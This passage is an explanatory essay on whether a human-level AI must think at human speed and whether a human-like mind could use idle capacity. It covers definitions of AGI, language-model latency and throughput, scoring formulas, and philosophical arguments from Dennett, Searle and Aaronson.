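# Whether a human-level AI must think at human speed, and whether a human-like mind could use capacity that people leave idle

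## What do the two claims say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks a person can do. Definitions differ on the details, and no test for AGI is generally accepted. People also disagree about how closely an AGI would resemble a human mind, and two claims come up in that disagreement. The speed claim is that a human-level AGI must think at about the speed of a person. The capacity claim is that people use only part of their mental capacity, and that an artificial mind with a similar design could use more of it.

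Each claim can mean several things, and the evidence that bears on one meaning often has no bearing on another.

### AGI and "human-level"

The term AGI has two separate origins, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper. In 2001 Shane Legg, who did not know of that paper, suggested it to Ben Goertzel as a book title. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the term's popularity to researchers who felt their field had shrunk to single tasks such as chess and wanted to return to pursuing broadly capable machines.

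Papers differ on which humans "human-level" refers to. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use the median person on most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tests to the system and a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then reporting the percentage of those adults the system beats. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to all such comparisons on the grounds that people differ so much in ability, culture, schooling and access to tools that "the level of a human" has no clear reference point. The objection applies equally to speed, since some people work far faster than others. The practical remedy is to state the human standard and the range of tasks each time, and to use "human-level" to mean matching that standard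 on those tasks.

Even with a stated standard, "human-level" is ambiguous in a way that matters for the speed claim. *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page from the research group AI Impacts, separates two common uses of the term. In one, a human-level system can reproduce what a human does at any cost and any speed, even if it costs ten billion dollars a year to run. In the other, it can replace a human worker, so it has to be about as cheap as the worker and usable in the same situations.

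According to the same page, if "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every skill, the first human-level machine will probably be much better than a person at many of them. Genewein and colleagues expect the same, because current models already exceed people in many respects while falling short in others. So a human-level system need not be human-like. In *Simon Moeller's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Moeller would drop the phrase because it leads readers to picture something "somewhat like a human".

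"Human-like" describes how a mind is built or how it works. The extreme case is a whole brain emulation, a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The speed claim is about human-level systems of any design, while the capacity claim is about human-like ones.

### How a language model produces an answer

Most of today's evidence about artificial minds comes from large language models. These are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units loosely modelled on brain cells. The connections between units vary in strength, and these strengths are called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the network makes a mistake, over billions or trillions of examples (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Running the trained network to answer a user's question is called inference.

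A language model handles text in tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token is about three quarters of an English word. To write, the model takes all the text so far, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and selects one. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the procedure. The model can't compute token 51 before token 50, because token 50 is part of the input for token 51. A long answer therefore takes many consecutive steps, as Raschka explains in *Autoregressive text generation*, and no amount of extra hardware lets this procedure run them all at once. When reading the user's question, however, the model can process the tokens in parallel, because they are all available from the start.

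Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought, and they call the computation that a trained model uses on a problem test-time compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the effect with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately gave "sugar cube" and then a poor explanation of how each line fit. A reasoning model went through the lines first, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. Longer reasoning does not always help, since chains of thought can also be repetitive or irrelevant. Users may not see all of the reasoning either. OpenAI counts and bills reasoning tokens as output even though they do not appear in the answer, so a model may produce hundreds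 of lines of reasoning for a one-line reply.

### Latency, throughput and serial speed

The speed of a system of this kind can mean at least three things. Latency is the time the system takes to give one answer. Throughput is the total work it does per second, including work done in parallel. Serial speed is the rate at which it can complete steps that each depend on the one before, and it limits any single train of thought.

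Suppose a server runs 1,000 conversations at once and each grows by 50 tokens per second, so the server's throughput is 50,000 tokens per second. Ignoring the time needed to read the question, a reply of 300 tokens (about 225 words) takes six seconds. If the model first writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning, the wait rises to 66 seconds. Adding a second, identical server doubles the throughput to 100,000 tokens per second, but the user still waits 66 seconds.

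The same holds for an office of a thousand accountants, which gets through many accounts without any one accountant thinking faster. Adding people shortens the wait when a job splits into independent parts, as when ten readers take one report each. It helps much less with a long calculation in which each line depends on the result of the one before.

Engineers who measure these systems keep the quantities apart for the same reason. AWS Labs' *Key metrics for benchmarking LLMs* has one metric for tokens per second across the whole system and another for each user. As more requests arrive, the system's rate rises until the hardware is saturated, while each user's rate falls. The 50 tokens per second in the example is therefore a rate under one particular load. *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), an internet draft still in progress, equates 50 milliseconds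 per token with 20 tokens per second, or about 900 words per minute. On that conversion, each conversation in the example advances at about 2,250 words per minute. A token is a unit of text, and nobody has shown how many tokens of a model's reasoning correspond to one step of a person's, so this rate can't be read directly as a speed of thought.

### Three readings of "necessarily"

The speed claim is a claim about what must be so, and "must" can rest on three different grounds.

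The claim may be true *by definition*, as it is true that a bachelor is unmarried. A machine that thought a thousand times faster than a person would then not be a counterexample, because a defender of the claim would not call it human-level. The relevant evidence is how people define the term and whether that definition is sensible. Published definitions differ. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed one of ten components of general intelligence, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because response speed depends partly on hardware and networks.

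The speed claim may instead be true *by mechanism*. In that case, the definition of "human-level" doesn't settle the speed, but something about how minds or machines work keeps it near the human one. For example, someone might hold that general intelligence takes so much computation that no feasible computer could run it faster than a brain does. This is an empirical claim, and a single computer that did so would refute it. Genewein and colleagues point out that digital computers can run faster or slower, or pause for any length of time. Whether a human-level mind running on such a computer could do the same, and over what range, depends on the mechanism.

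Or the claim may be true only *by circumstance*, of the systems people happen to build. If every chatbot on the market wrote at about the speed its customers read, the reason might be commercial. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models the trade-off providers face. Up to a point, spreading a model over more chips makes each conversation faster, but it also raises the cost of every token. A provider whose customers won't pay for speed therefore has reason to sell a slower service, and a change in prices would change the speed.

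Mechanism and circumstance can be hard to tell apart. Erdil also finds that a given model on a given type of chip has a minimum time per token, even for a provider with unlimited money. Beyond a certain number of chips, passing results between them adds more time than sharing the work saves. This limit is physical, but it is specific to that model and those chips, and a different chip or network design would change it.

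"About as fast" also implies two bounds on speed, since it rules out being much slower than a person and being much faster. Each bound needs its own support. Burnell and colleagues mention the self-driving car, which has to identify a hazard quickly as well as correctly. Such an example can support the lower bound but has no bearing on the upper one.

### Three readings of "unused potential"

The capacity claim has a similar problem with the idea that people use only part of what they have.

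Taken literally, the second claim is about *idle tissue*, meaning parts of the brain that do no work. The popular saying that people use ten percent of their brains is a version of this claim, and neuroscientists regard it as a myth. In an artificial network, the equivalent would be units or weights that contribute nothing to the output.

A second meaning is *untrained skill*. A woman who never studied Portuguese could probably have learned it. Her potential is a state that the same brain could have reached with different experience, not a dormant region reserved for the language. For an artificial network, the corresponding question is how much more it could do at the same size with longer or better training.

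Another kind of idle capacity is *unspent effort*, when someone has a skill but doesn't use it on a particular occasion. A student who knows how to check a proof may skip the check because it is late, or because the answer looks right. Test-time compute is the nearest equivalent in a language model, and the riddle above is a small example.

A brain scan that found activity everywhere would be strong evidence against the claim that some brain tissue is idle, but it would not settle whether the woman could learn Portuguese or whether the student could have tried harder.

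Distinguishing capacity, learned ability and performance helps separate these meanings. Capacity is what a brain or network could store or do with its existing parts, learned ability is what it has already learned to do, and performance is what it actually does. For example, a pianist's brain and hands might be capable of a difficult concerto (capacity), but he has only learned a sonata (learned ability), and tonight he is tired and plays it badly (performance). Untrained skill is the gap between the concerto he could learn and the sonata he has learned. Unspent effort is part of the gap between how well he can play the sonata and how well he plays it tonight.

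Testers can directly observe only performance. If a system passes a test, it had at least the ability needed to pass. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the test may not have brought it out. AI researchers use "elicitation" to mean getting a trained model to show ability it already has, through better prompts, tools, more thinking time or light further training. Burnell and colleagues make a related distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do. They also note that testing a model together with its tools has an awkward result, because the score then depends partly on the software around the model, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

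### What connects the claims

Both claims draw a conclusion about an artificial mind from facts about people, but the speed claim assumes that the machine would share a human limit, while the capacity claim assumes that a machine with a roughly human design would escape one. A person can consistently believe both, but then has to explain why a human-like machine would think at our speed without leaving capacity unused as we do. The capacity argument could also support the opposite conclusion, since if people leave capacity unused because of how their minds are built, a machine built the same way might do so too. Whether either claim holds depends on whether the limit comes from the design of the mind, the biological material, or the life a particular person has led. A whole brain emulation would copy the design and replace the material, which is why it recurs as a test case for both claims.

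Another, simpler connection is that thinking harder takes more steps, so a mind with a fixed serial speed must take longer to answer. In the earlier example, 3,000 tokens of reasoning increased the reply time from six seconds to 66. At ten times the serial speed, the same reasoning and reply would take 6.6 seconds.

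## Does "human-level" include human speed by definition?

The simplest argument that a human-level AI must think at human speed relies only on the meaning of "human-level". A version of it came up in November 2011 in the comments on *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (lukeprog, 2011), a LessWrong post that collected objections to the idea that AI systems might design ever better successors in a runaway process. A commenter, faul_sname, wrote that even a single "human-equivalent" AI would almost certainly far exceed people in some domains, because people are so bad at certain things that a pocket calculator does better. Another commenter, Logos01, replied that such an AI was "not especially likely" to outdo a person at any particular task, and called this "nearly tautological".

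They were arguing about abilities of every kind. Applied to speed, the argument goes like this:

1. A human-level AGI is equal to a person in every ability that counts towards intelligence.
2. Speed of thought is one of those abilities.
3. Therefore a human-level AGI thinks at the speed of a person.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but faul_sname rejected the first premise, replying that the statement is "nowhere near tautological" unless "human-level" means roughly equal to humans in all domains. In that case, the term covers humans, possibly whole brain emulations, and the tiny fraction of other AGIs that are "effectively human", which makes it useless for talking about AI in general.

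This reply has held up well. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, it got full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage. Suppose engineers fixed every weakness of such a system and left its mathematical ability unchanged. The first premise implies that the system would still not be human-level until the engineers made it worse at mathematics, but few people use "human-level" that way.

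Logos01's wording is also too weak to make the speed claim a tautology, because "not especially likely" allows exceptions. Elsewhere in the thread, Logos01 said that "human-equivalent" covers Karl Childers, the intellectually disabled hero of the film *Sling Blade*, just as much as Sherlock Holmes. If so, even strict equality with "a person" allows a wide range of speeds.

Logos01's second point is better, and it concerns how machines work rather than what "human-level" means. A program does not inherit every ability of the computer it runs on. A word processor can't win a video game, and an AGI would not automatically do sums at the speed of its chip. That is a fair warning against assuming superhuman skills, but it gives no reason to think that such skills are impossible.

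### A floor or a ceiling

Most of the disagreement is about whether "human-level" means "equal to" a human or "at least as good as" one. Suppose a professional translator needs 30 minutes for a page, and three machines produce translations of the same quality. Machine A takes 30 seconds, B takes 30 minutes and C takes 30 days. If the standard is "equal to", only B is human-level. If it is "at least as good as", A and B both are. If speed does not count, all three are.

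Suppose a person takes time *h* to do a task and a machine takes time *m* to do it equally well. If "human-level" means "at least as good as" a human, then *m* ≤ *h*, so the machine can't be slower than the person. If it means "equal to" a human, then *m* = *h*, or nearly so, and the machine can't be much faster either. The claim that a human-level AI must think at human speed requires both limits, so the "at least as good as" definition supports only the first.

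The definition of AGI included speed from the start, as a minimum. Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper, which Burnell and colleagues quote, described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Hendrycks and colleagues also set a minimum with the phrase "match or exceed". Researchers surveyed AI experts in 2016 and 2022 using a stricter definition, reproduced by AI Impacts, which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

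AI Impacts also considers a looser standard, "competitive with a human", under which a machine could have some superhuman talents and lack some human skills. It rejects this standard as hard to define usefully, since a company may already pay more for a microscope than for a worker, yet nobody would call the microscope an AGI. The usual wording therefore remains "at least as good as" a human, and a machine that meets this standard could easily be much faster than a human.

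### Speed as a tenth of the score

Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly include speed as one of ten components in their definition of AGI. Each component is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 signifies AGI. The components come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. Speed is among them because tests of human intelligence measure processing speed, or how quickly a person performs simple cognitive tasks.

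The 10 points for speed come from ten subtests worth one point each:

- searching a text or picture for a target
- comparing items placed side by side or further apart
- reading
- writing or copying
- simple arithmetic
- reacting to a single signal
- reacting to one of several possible signals
- noticing a small difference
- judging two items on some attribute, such as which number is larger
- moving a mouse pointer, which can be a virtual one

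On each of the battery's ten tests, a system earns the point if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult, and it earns nothing extra for being faster. A machine that reads a thousand times as fast as a person gets the same single point as one that only keeps pace.

Time that a system spends "thinking" counts against it. On the arithmetic item 72 ÷ 2, a reasoning model that wrote 3,000 tokens before answering, at 50 tokens per second, would take a minute and lose a point it could have won by answering at once. More test-time compute can therefore raise a model's reasoning score and lower its speed score.

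GPT-4 and GPT-5 each got 3 of the 10 points for speed, which they earned in reading, writing and arithmetic. These low scores don't show that the models think slowly, because many of the speed items use pictures or sounds, which GPT-4 could not process at all and GPT-5 processed slowly. That doesn't explain every zero, though, since some of the failed subtests include plain text items, such as choosing the larger of 5.11 and 5.9. Both models are now old, and their scores are more useful for seeing how the test works than for judging current systems.

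Response time also affects scores outside the speed component. Six points for retrieval fluency depend on how much a system can produce within a time limit, typically 60 seconds, on tasks such as listing uses for a pencil, words that rhyme with "tone", or ways to get a reluctant child to school. Another point, for natural conversation, requires the system to talk without long delays. Together with the 10 points for speed, at least 17 of the 100 points depend on time. A system that answered flawlessly but very slowly could therefore score 83, rather than the 90 it would get if it lost only the speed points.

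The battery is a limited test of speed of thought for two reasons. The speed items are all simple, so a system could score all 10 points and still need a week for an essay that takes a person an afternoon. Hendrycks and colleagues also allow the tester to compare either latency or throughput with the human figure. They suggest measuring reading speed by the delay before a model's first output token on a 100,000-token prompt, which is about the length of a novel. Because a language model processes a prompt in parallel, a good result on this measure is weak evidence about its serial speed.

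### What a slow system would lose

Whether speed is *necessary* for AGI under such a definition depends partly on how the scores are combined. Take a system that is perfect in nine components and scores 1 out of 100 on speed. (The real battery marks speed in steps of ten, so the 1 is only for illustration.) Hendrycks and colleagues add up the points, which amounts to taking the arithmetic mean:

(9 × 100 + 1) / 10 = 90.1

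The system is not an AGI, since it falls short of 100, but it looks nearly there. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to this kind of average because strength in one area can make up for near-total failure in another. He proposes a family of means with an adjustable exponent *p*. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the mean is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

At *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down harder. At *p* = 0, where the formula as written breaks down, its limit is the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores. For the slow system that gives

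(100⁹ × 1)^(1/10) = 10^1.8 ≈ 63

At *p* = −1, M(p) is the harmonic mean, 10 / (9/100 + 1/1), or about 9. Fourati's coherence score is the average of M(p) over all *p* from −1 to 1, which is about 56 for the slow system.

| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect except for speed (1 of 100) | 90 | 63 | 9 | 56 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |
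| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are Fourati's. He starts from a total of 58 for GPT-5, though Hendrycks and colleagues now give 57. GPT-5's score is low because of its zero for long-term memory storage, not its 3 points for speed. The geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero, so Fourati's formula replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The 16 therefore depends partly on how small that number is.

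Depending on the formula, the slow system is thus nine-tenths of the way to AGI, a little over half, or less than a tenth. Fourati favors the stricter formulas, arguing that abilities depend on one another. In people, he notes, limits on working memory or processing speed can hold back reasoning, and in complex machines the weakest part often limits the whole. He also points out that GPT-5's coherence score of 24 is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because the two scales measure different things and there is no reason to expect their numbers to match.

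The weakest-part argument is persuasive for memory. A system that can't retain what happened yesterday will fail at a month-long project however well it reasons. The argument is less persuasive for speed, because a slow system with no other faults still reaches the right answer, just later. A late answer is as bad as a wrong one when a car has to brake, but the delay hardly matters for a proof that nobody else can find. A single formula for all tasks has to count slowness the same way in both cases.

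None of the formulas lowers a system's score for being too fast. Every score is capped at 100, so once a system matches people on speed, running it faster doesn't change any of the four scores.

### Definitions that leave speed out

Burnell and colleagues list ten cognitive faculties, including perception, learning, memory and reasoning, and speed is not one of them. They accept that speed is partly cognitive, because how long a problem takes depends on the strategy a system uses and how well it connects the problem to what it already knows. But speed also depends on the hardware and the network, so they think it doesn't quite fit as a faculty. They still want testers to measure it across all ten faculties, because a system that books a flight in a minute is far more useful than one that needs six hours.

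Moving a trained network to a faster chip, without changing the network itself, may raise its speed score on the battery by Hendrycks and colleagues, and therefore its total score. But its profile across the ten faculties would stay the same as long as the tasks had no deadlines.

The hardware argument is not entirely convincing, however. Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing a system as a whole, including its built-in tools. If a calculator can be part of the system, it is hard to see why a chip can't be. A person's speed also depends on physical equipment. A better reason to report speed separately is that a single total hides the difference between a system that can't do a task and one that does it slowly. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the ten component scores along with the total, and they describe their equal weights as one choice among many.

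AI Impacts distinguishes two uses of "human-level" that have different consequences for speed. In the first, the system can reproduce what a person does "at any cost and speed." This sets no minimum speed, so machine C, which takes 30 days per page, would qualify. AI Impacts considers this the relevant sense for asking how people will react to human-level AI, or whether such a system would acquire resources illicitly. The second sense, in which the system can replace a worker at a worker's cost, is the relevant one for employment and economic growth.

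A definition based on replacing human workers includes speed indirectly, because speed affects the cost of each job. AI Impacts points out that an early system might cost only a few orders of magnitude more per hour than a person and also be much slower. A system that costs 100 times as much per hour and takes 50 times as long would cost 5,000 times as much per job.

But replacement does not always require human speed. Ten copies that each work at a tenth of the translator's pace, for a tenth of the wage, would deliver as many pages per month for the same money. A publisher with a long list of books might accept that, but a court needs an interpreter who can keep up with the witness. So in this sense of "human-level", the job determines how fast the AI must be, and the requirement is sometimes on throughput and sometimes on latency.

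Genewein and colleagues attach no speed condition to their median-human standard for AGI. They include speed only in their account of superintelligence. A superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It would also do the same tasks faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

Although a tenfold speed-up is a mark of superintelligence, the definition doesn't require an ordinary AGI to be slower than that. The speed-up is relative to a large organisation and comes on top of better results, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already. A system of median ability that worked fast would still fit their description of AGI.

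### Definitions with a time limit in them

Other definitions mention time explicitly, so they seem the most likely to link human level to human speed. Richard Ngo proposed one in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). A system is a "*t*-AGI" if it outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI would have to beat people at recognising objects or answering trivia questions. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at exam papers, short articles and most white-collar tasks. A one-month AGI would have to beat them at founding a startup or writing a new operating system.

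This definition limits only the humans' time. In the comments below the post, someone who is evidently Ngo explains that the framework is meant to compare what AIs can do "in any amount of time" with what humans can do in a limited time. A system that spent a year on each exam paper could still be a one-hour AGI. The *t* measures how demanding a task is by how long humans would work on it, much as a hiking guide might call a route a "four-hour walk" however fast the reader walks.

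Ngo deliberately set aside how much computation the AI may use, because he expected that once a system could do a task at all, it could almost always do it with a negligible share of the world's computers. He also kept speed and quality apart in his forecasts. He predicted that at the end of 2025 the best humans would still be better than neural networks at writing novels, "though much slower". This describes a machine that is faster than people but below their level, which suggests that he did not equate speed with level.

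One commenter objected that human time is a flawed unit because the time a person takes over a task can leave out the learning the task requires. The physicist Edward Witten could answer some questions about string theory in one second, but only because he had spent years building up the intuitions.

*The Relativity of AGI*, by Angshul Majumdar, instead limits the machine's time. Its formal definition counts a system as an AGI only relative to a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget. The budget covers computation, memory, number of training samples or episodes, elapsed time, and use of external tools. A system that qualifies with an hour for each task might not qualify with ten minutes. Speed is therefore part of the definition, but again only as a minimum, because finishing early never breaks the budget. Whoever sets the budget chooses the minimum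 speed, and nothing in the mathematics ties it to human speed.

The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, and time is one of those resources. A system with unlimited time for every problem would not need intelligence in this sense. But the environment determines how scarce time is, and it may allow much more or much less than people are used to.

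José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe addressed the difficulty of measurement in 2010 by proposing an "anytime" intelligence test, meant to assess any system, biological or artificial, from very slow to very fast. The examiner can stop the test at any moment and still get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. Covering that range of speeds would be pointless if only systems at human speed could be intelligent.

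At the far end is a measure with no clock at all. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every task μ that a computer could in principle simulate. V is the agent's expected reward on the task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks carry more weight. The formula has no term for the time the agent takes. The agent and the task take turns, and the agent can take any amount of time over each of its turns.

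Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter measure to give their informal definitions some grounding. They also describe the agent that scores highest on it, a mathematical construction called AIXI. No computer running AIXI exactly would ever finish working out its first move, so real systems can only approximate it. Many people would take that as a sign that the measure omits something important, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that speed is essential to intelligence as we know it. His argument supports a minimum speed for intelligence but not a maximum.

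### Choosing a definition for a purpose

All these definitions are attempts to make a vague word usable, and evidence about machines will not show which is correct. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares five families of AGI definitions and argues that they measure different quantities rather than giving rival estimates of one. A phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", he writes, leaves at least three choices open: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort.

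Aguilera Briones then applies the definitions to the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance could support the claim. Those based on psychometric tests, on the efficiency of learning new skills, or on levels of capability do not, and there is too little evidence about the replacement of workers to judge the claim by economic definitions. He did all the scoring himself and nobody else has yet repeated it, so it is more an illustration than a finding. But it shows how the verdict on the same system can depend on the definition.

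The time allowed is another of these hidden choices, and it can reverse a verdict just as easily. Machine C translates as well as a professional but takes a month, so whether it counts as "human-level" depends on how much time it is allowed.

Aguilera Briones suggests asking what a concept is needed for rather than what it really means. For someone who wants to know whether machines will replace translators, "human-level" needs to include a minimum speed based on how translators work. For someone who wants to know whether a machine can do everything a mind can do, speed may be a distraction, and it makes sense to report it separately. But the claim that human-level AI must think at human speed needs a purpose for which a maximum speed would be useful, and none of the definitions above has one.

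One purpose that would require a limit on speed is building a machine that nobody can tell from a person. In the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge questions a machine and a human and has to decide which is which. A machine that multiplied two ten-digit numbers instantly would reveal itself as a machine. But the limit applies only to when the answer appears, so a machine that finished the multiplication in a microsecond could pass by waiting before it replied. AI Impacts also notes that people who talk about human-level AI usually do not mean that it should be indistinguishable from a human.

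## Can a mind far slower than a human still be intelligent?

Including a minimum speed in the definition of intelligence does not show that intelligence needs one. Daniel Dennett's *Fast Thinking* (1987) offers a reason to think it does. It compares two machines that run the same program, one about a million times slower than the other and perhaps made of beer cans tied together with string. Both compute the same function, so in one sense they have the same capabilities, but only the fast machine can guide a body through the real world.

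That difference is decisive for Dennett because he thinks the powers that matter in a mind are the ones that get a body through life: seeing, hearing, talking, deciding and acting. The fast machine has those powers, and its twin lacks them only because it is slow. He concludes that we may call the fast machine "literally a mind", but not its twin.

A machine that runs a million times slower than another takes about eleven and a half days to do what the other does in one second. If the faster machine needs half a second to detect a child in the road, the slower one needs nearly six days.

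Dennett means speed relative to the surroundings. He does not believe that something special happens above a certain number of steps per second. In a universe where the events that mattered unfolded a hundred times slower, a mind could slow down a hundredfold and lose nothing. In our universe, that slowed mind would be "worse than moronic". By the same reasoning, the beer-can machine would count as a mind if the world around it slowed down a millionfold.

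Oddly, this means that the machine can gain or lose a mind without any change inside it. Some abilities depend on circumstances in that way, but we usually distinguish having an ability from having the chance to use it. A swimmer stranded in a desert still knows how to swim. Dennett's wording is compatible with this distinction, since he says that a creature too slow to fend for itself is not "practically intelligent". He also allows that if computers proved too slow to act as intelligences in our world, a correct theory of mind built into them would still be correct. On that view, the slow machine could have the right workings but be too slow to be useful.

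### The Chinese Room in slow motion

Dennett was replying to John Searle, whose *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) introduced a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to send back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, in a man or in a computer.

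The philosopher Clark Glymour, in *Buy and Use Thinking Things Through* (1998), objects that the man would be far too slow. He argues that a reply that takes a millennium is not conversation, just as a puckering of the lips that takes a year is not a kiss. He says understanding requires running the right programs "fast enough".

A language model with 100 billion weights typically does about 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token. The man would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token if he did one operation per second without sleeping.

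Selmer Bringsjord and David Ferrucci answered that the man could have a computer in the room to tell him quickly what to do. Glymour replied that the computer would then be running the program, so the man's ignorance wouldn't show whether the computer understood. His reply to them is fair, but it doesn't show that speed is part of understanding. Kisses and conversations need another person present at the time, but two people who write to each other twice a year can still understand every word.

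Searle wrote in *Can Computers Think?* (1984) that it doesn't matter "how rapid the calculations made by the computer are", because a program handles symbols by their shape alone, and handling them faster does not give them a meaning. After rereading Dennett's chapter for a 1995 exchange in The New York Review of Books, he complained that Dennett assumes anything that behaves as if it had mental states must have them. If Searle is right, neither the slow machine nor the fast one understands anything, so his position does not support a minimum speed.

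Other philosophers think the slowness of the room misleads us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a comparison that Paul and Patricia Churchland devised and Steven Pinker took up. Someone waves a magnet, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The conclusion is wrong because a hand moves far too slowly to produce visible waves. Pinker thinks Searle similarly slows computation down until we no longer recognise it as understanding.

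The comparison could also help Dennett, since waving a magnet doesn't produce visible light. But it does produce electromagnetic waves, which differ from visible light only in frequency. Whether to call them "light" is a choice of words, and the same may be true of calling a very slow process "thought".

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tim Maudlin holds that extreme slowness violates no necessary condition on thinking or consciousness. In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), he also gives no weight to the feeling that beer cans or water pipes could not be conscious. He can't see how pulses of water could give rise to a toothache, but he finds it just as hard to see how impulses along neurons do.

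The case against Dennett is more concrete if we imagine a woman whose brain runs a hundred times slower in every respect, including the rate at which she forgets. She takes most of a day to read a letter that once took ten minutes, and several days to write back. Her reply is the same one she would have written before. In it, she responds to the joke in the second paragraph and corrects a mistake about her sister. Anyone who says she no longer understands the letter has to name something besides speed that is missing from her reading.

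The condition about forgetting is important because if her thoughts slowed down but her memories faded at the old rate, she might forget the start of a sentence before she reached the end, and so understand less. Dennett's slow machine does not have this problem, because it goes through the same steps as its twin in the same order.

The encyclopedia also describes the reverse case, in which we meet aliens who process information a thousand times faster than we do. We would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages. Dennett could agree, because we would still think fast enough to deal with our traffic and weather, though we might be very bad at negotiating with the aliens.

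### How much slowness a task allows

Dennett's argument is strongest for tasks that have a deadline. He imagines someone defending Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles by insisting that the right software could be written. The software would run a thousand times too slowly to intercept any missiles, so nobody would accept it as a missile defence.

Suppose a person needs time *h* to work something out, the deadline is *d*, and a machine is *k* times slower than the person. The machine succeeds if *k* × *h* ≤ *d*, so the greatest slowdown it can afford is *d* / *h*. With rough figures chosen for illustration:

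| Task | Human thinking time | Deadline | Greatest slowdown allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a child in the road | 1 second | 2 seconds | 2 times |
| Replying in a conversation | 1 second | 5 seconds | 5 times |
| One move of correspondence chess | 10 minutes | 5 days | 720 times |
| Proving a theorem | 1 year | None | No limit |

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move. A machine 500 times slower than a person could play it well but could not drive safely. Dennett's slow machine, a million times slower than a person, would fail at both, since it would take 19 years to choose a single move.

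A proof that took a machine a million years would be no use to anyone now alive, and the machine would have to keep working all that time, but the proof would be as valid as one finished tomorrow. A proof is valid because each line follows from earlier ones, and a reader can check that without knowing when it was written.

The inequality also shows that slowing the world down would help as much as speeding the machine up, because a slower world lengthens every deadline. But a million copies of the slow machine would not brake any sooner than one.

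A slow mind can sometimes meet a deadline by preparing in advance. An airbag inflates in a few hundredths of a second, before the driver could react, but its engineers had years to design it. A mind too slow to drive might still design a simple, fast controller that could. Preparation doesn't fully answer Dennett's argument, though, because the mind would have to survive long enough to prepare.

### Programs that need only time

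Ignoring time altogether when judging a mathematician leads to trouble, even though a late proof is still a proof. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, discusses a letter that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. The letter concerns how to decide whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols in a given formal system, which is a set of axioms and rules exact enough for a machine to check a proof. If each symbol is a 0 or a 1, a computer can decide this by listing all 2ⁿ strings of *n* symbols and checking whether any of them encodes a proof of the statement.

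This program is simple and has no mathematical insight, yet with unlimited time it would find every proof up to any length we chose. The same method solves sudokus, jigsaws and any other puzzle with a finite number of possible answers that a computer can check. If time didn't count, we would have to call almost any program that can list and check possibilities highly intelligent. Some limit on time therefore seems necessary for the word "intelligent" to be meaningful.

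Aaronson finds a similar limit in the everyday use of "know". He suggests that knowing Spanish means having a method for answering a huge range of questions "in a reasonable amount of time". A man who could translate any sentence by trying every possible combination of English words until he recognised the right one would not know Spanish in that sense, because he would take too long.

"Reasonable" here refers to how the time needed for a problem grows as the problem gets bigger, not to whether a machine is about as fast as a person. Computational complexity theory, Aaronson's field, studies this growth and mainly distinguishes polynomial growth, such as *n* or *n*², from exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. Gödel asked what would follow if a machine could find proofs in a time proportional to *n*², and he thought it could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing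 the axioms.

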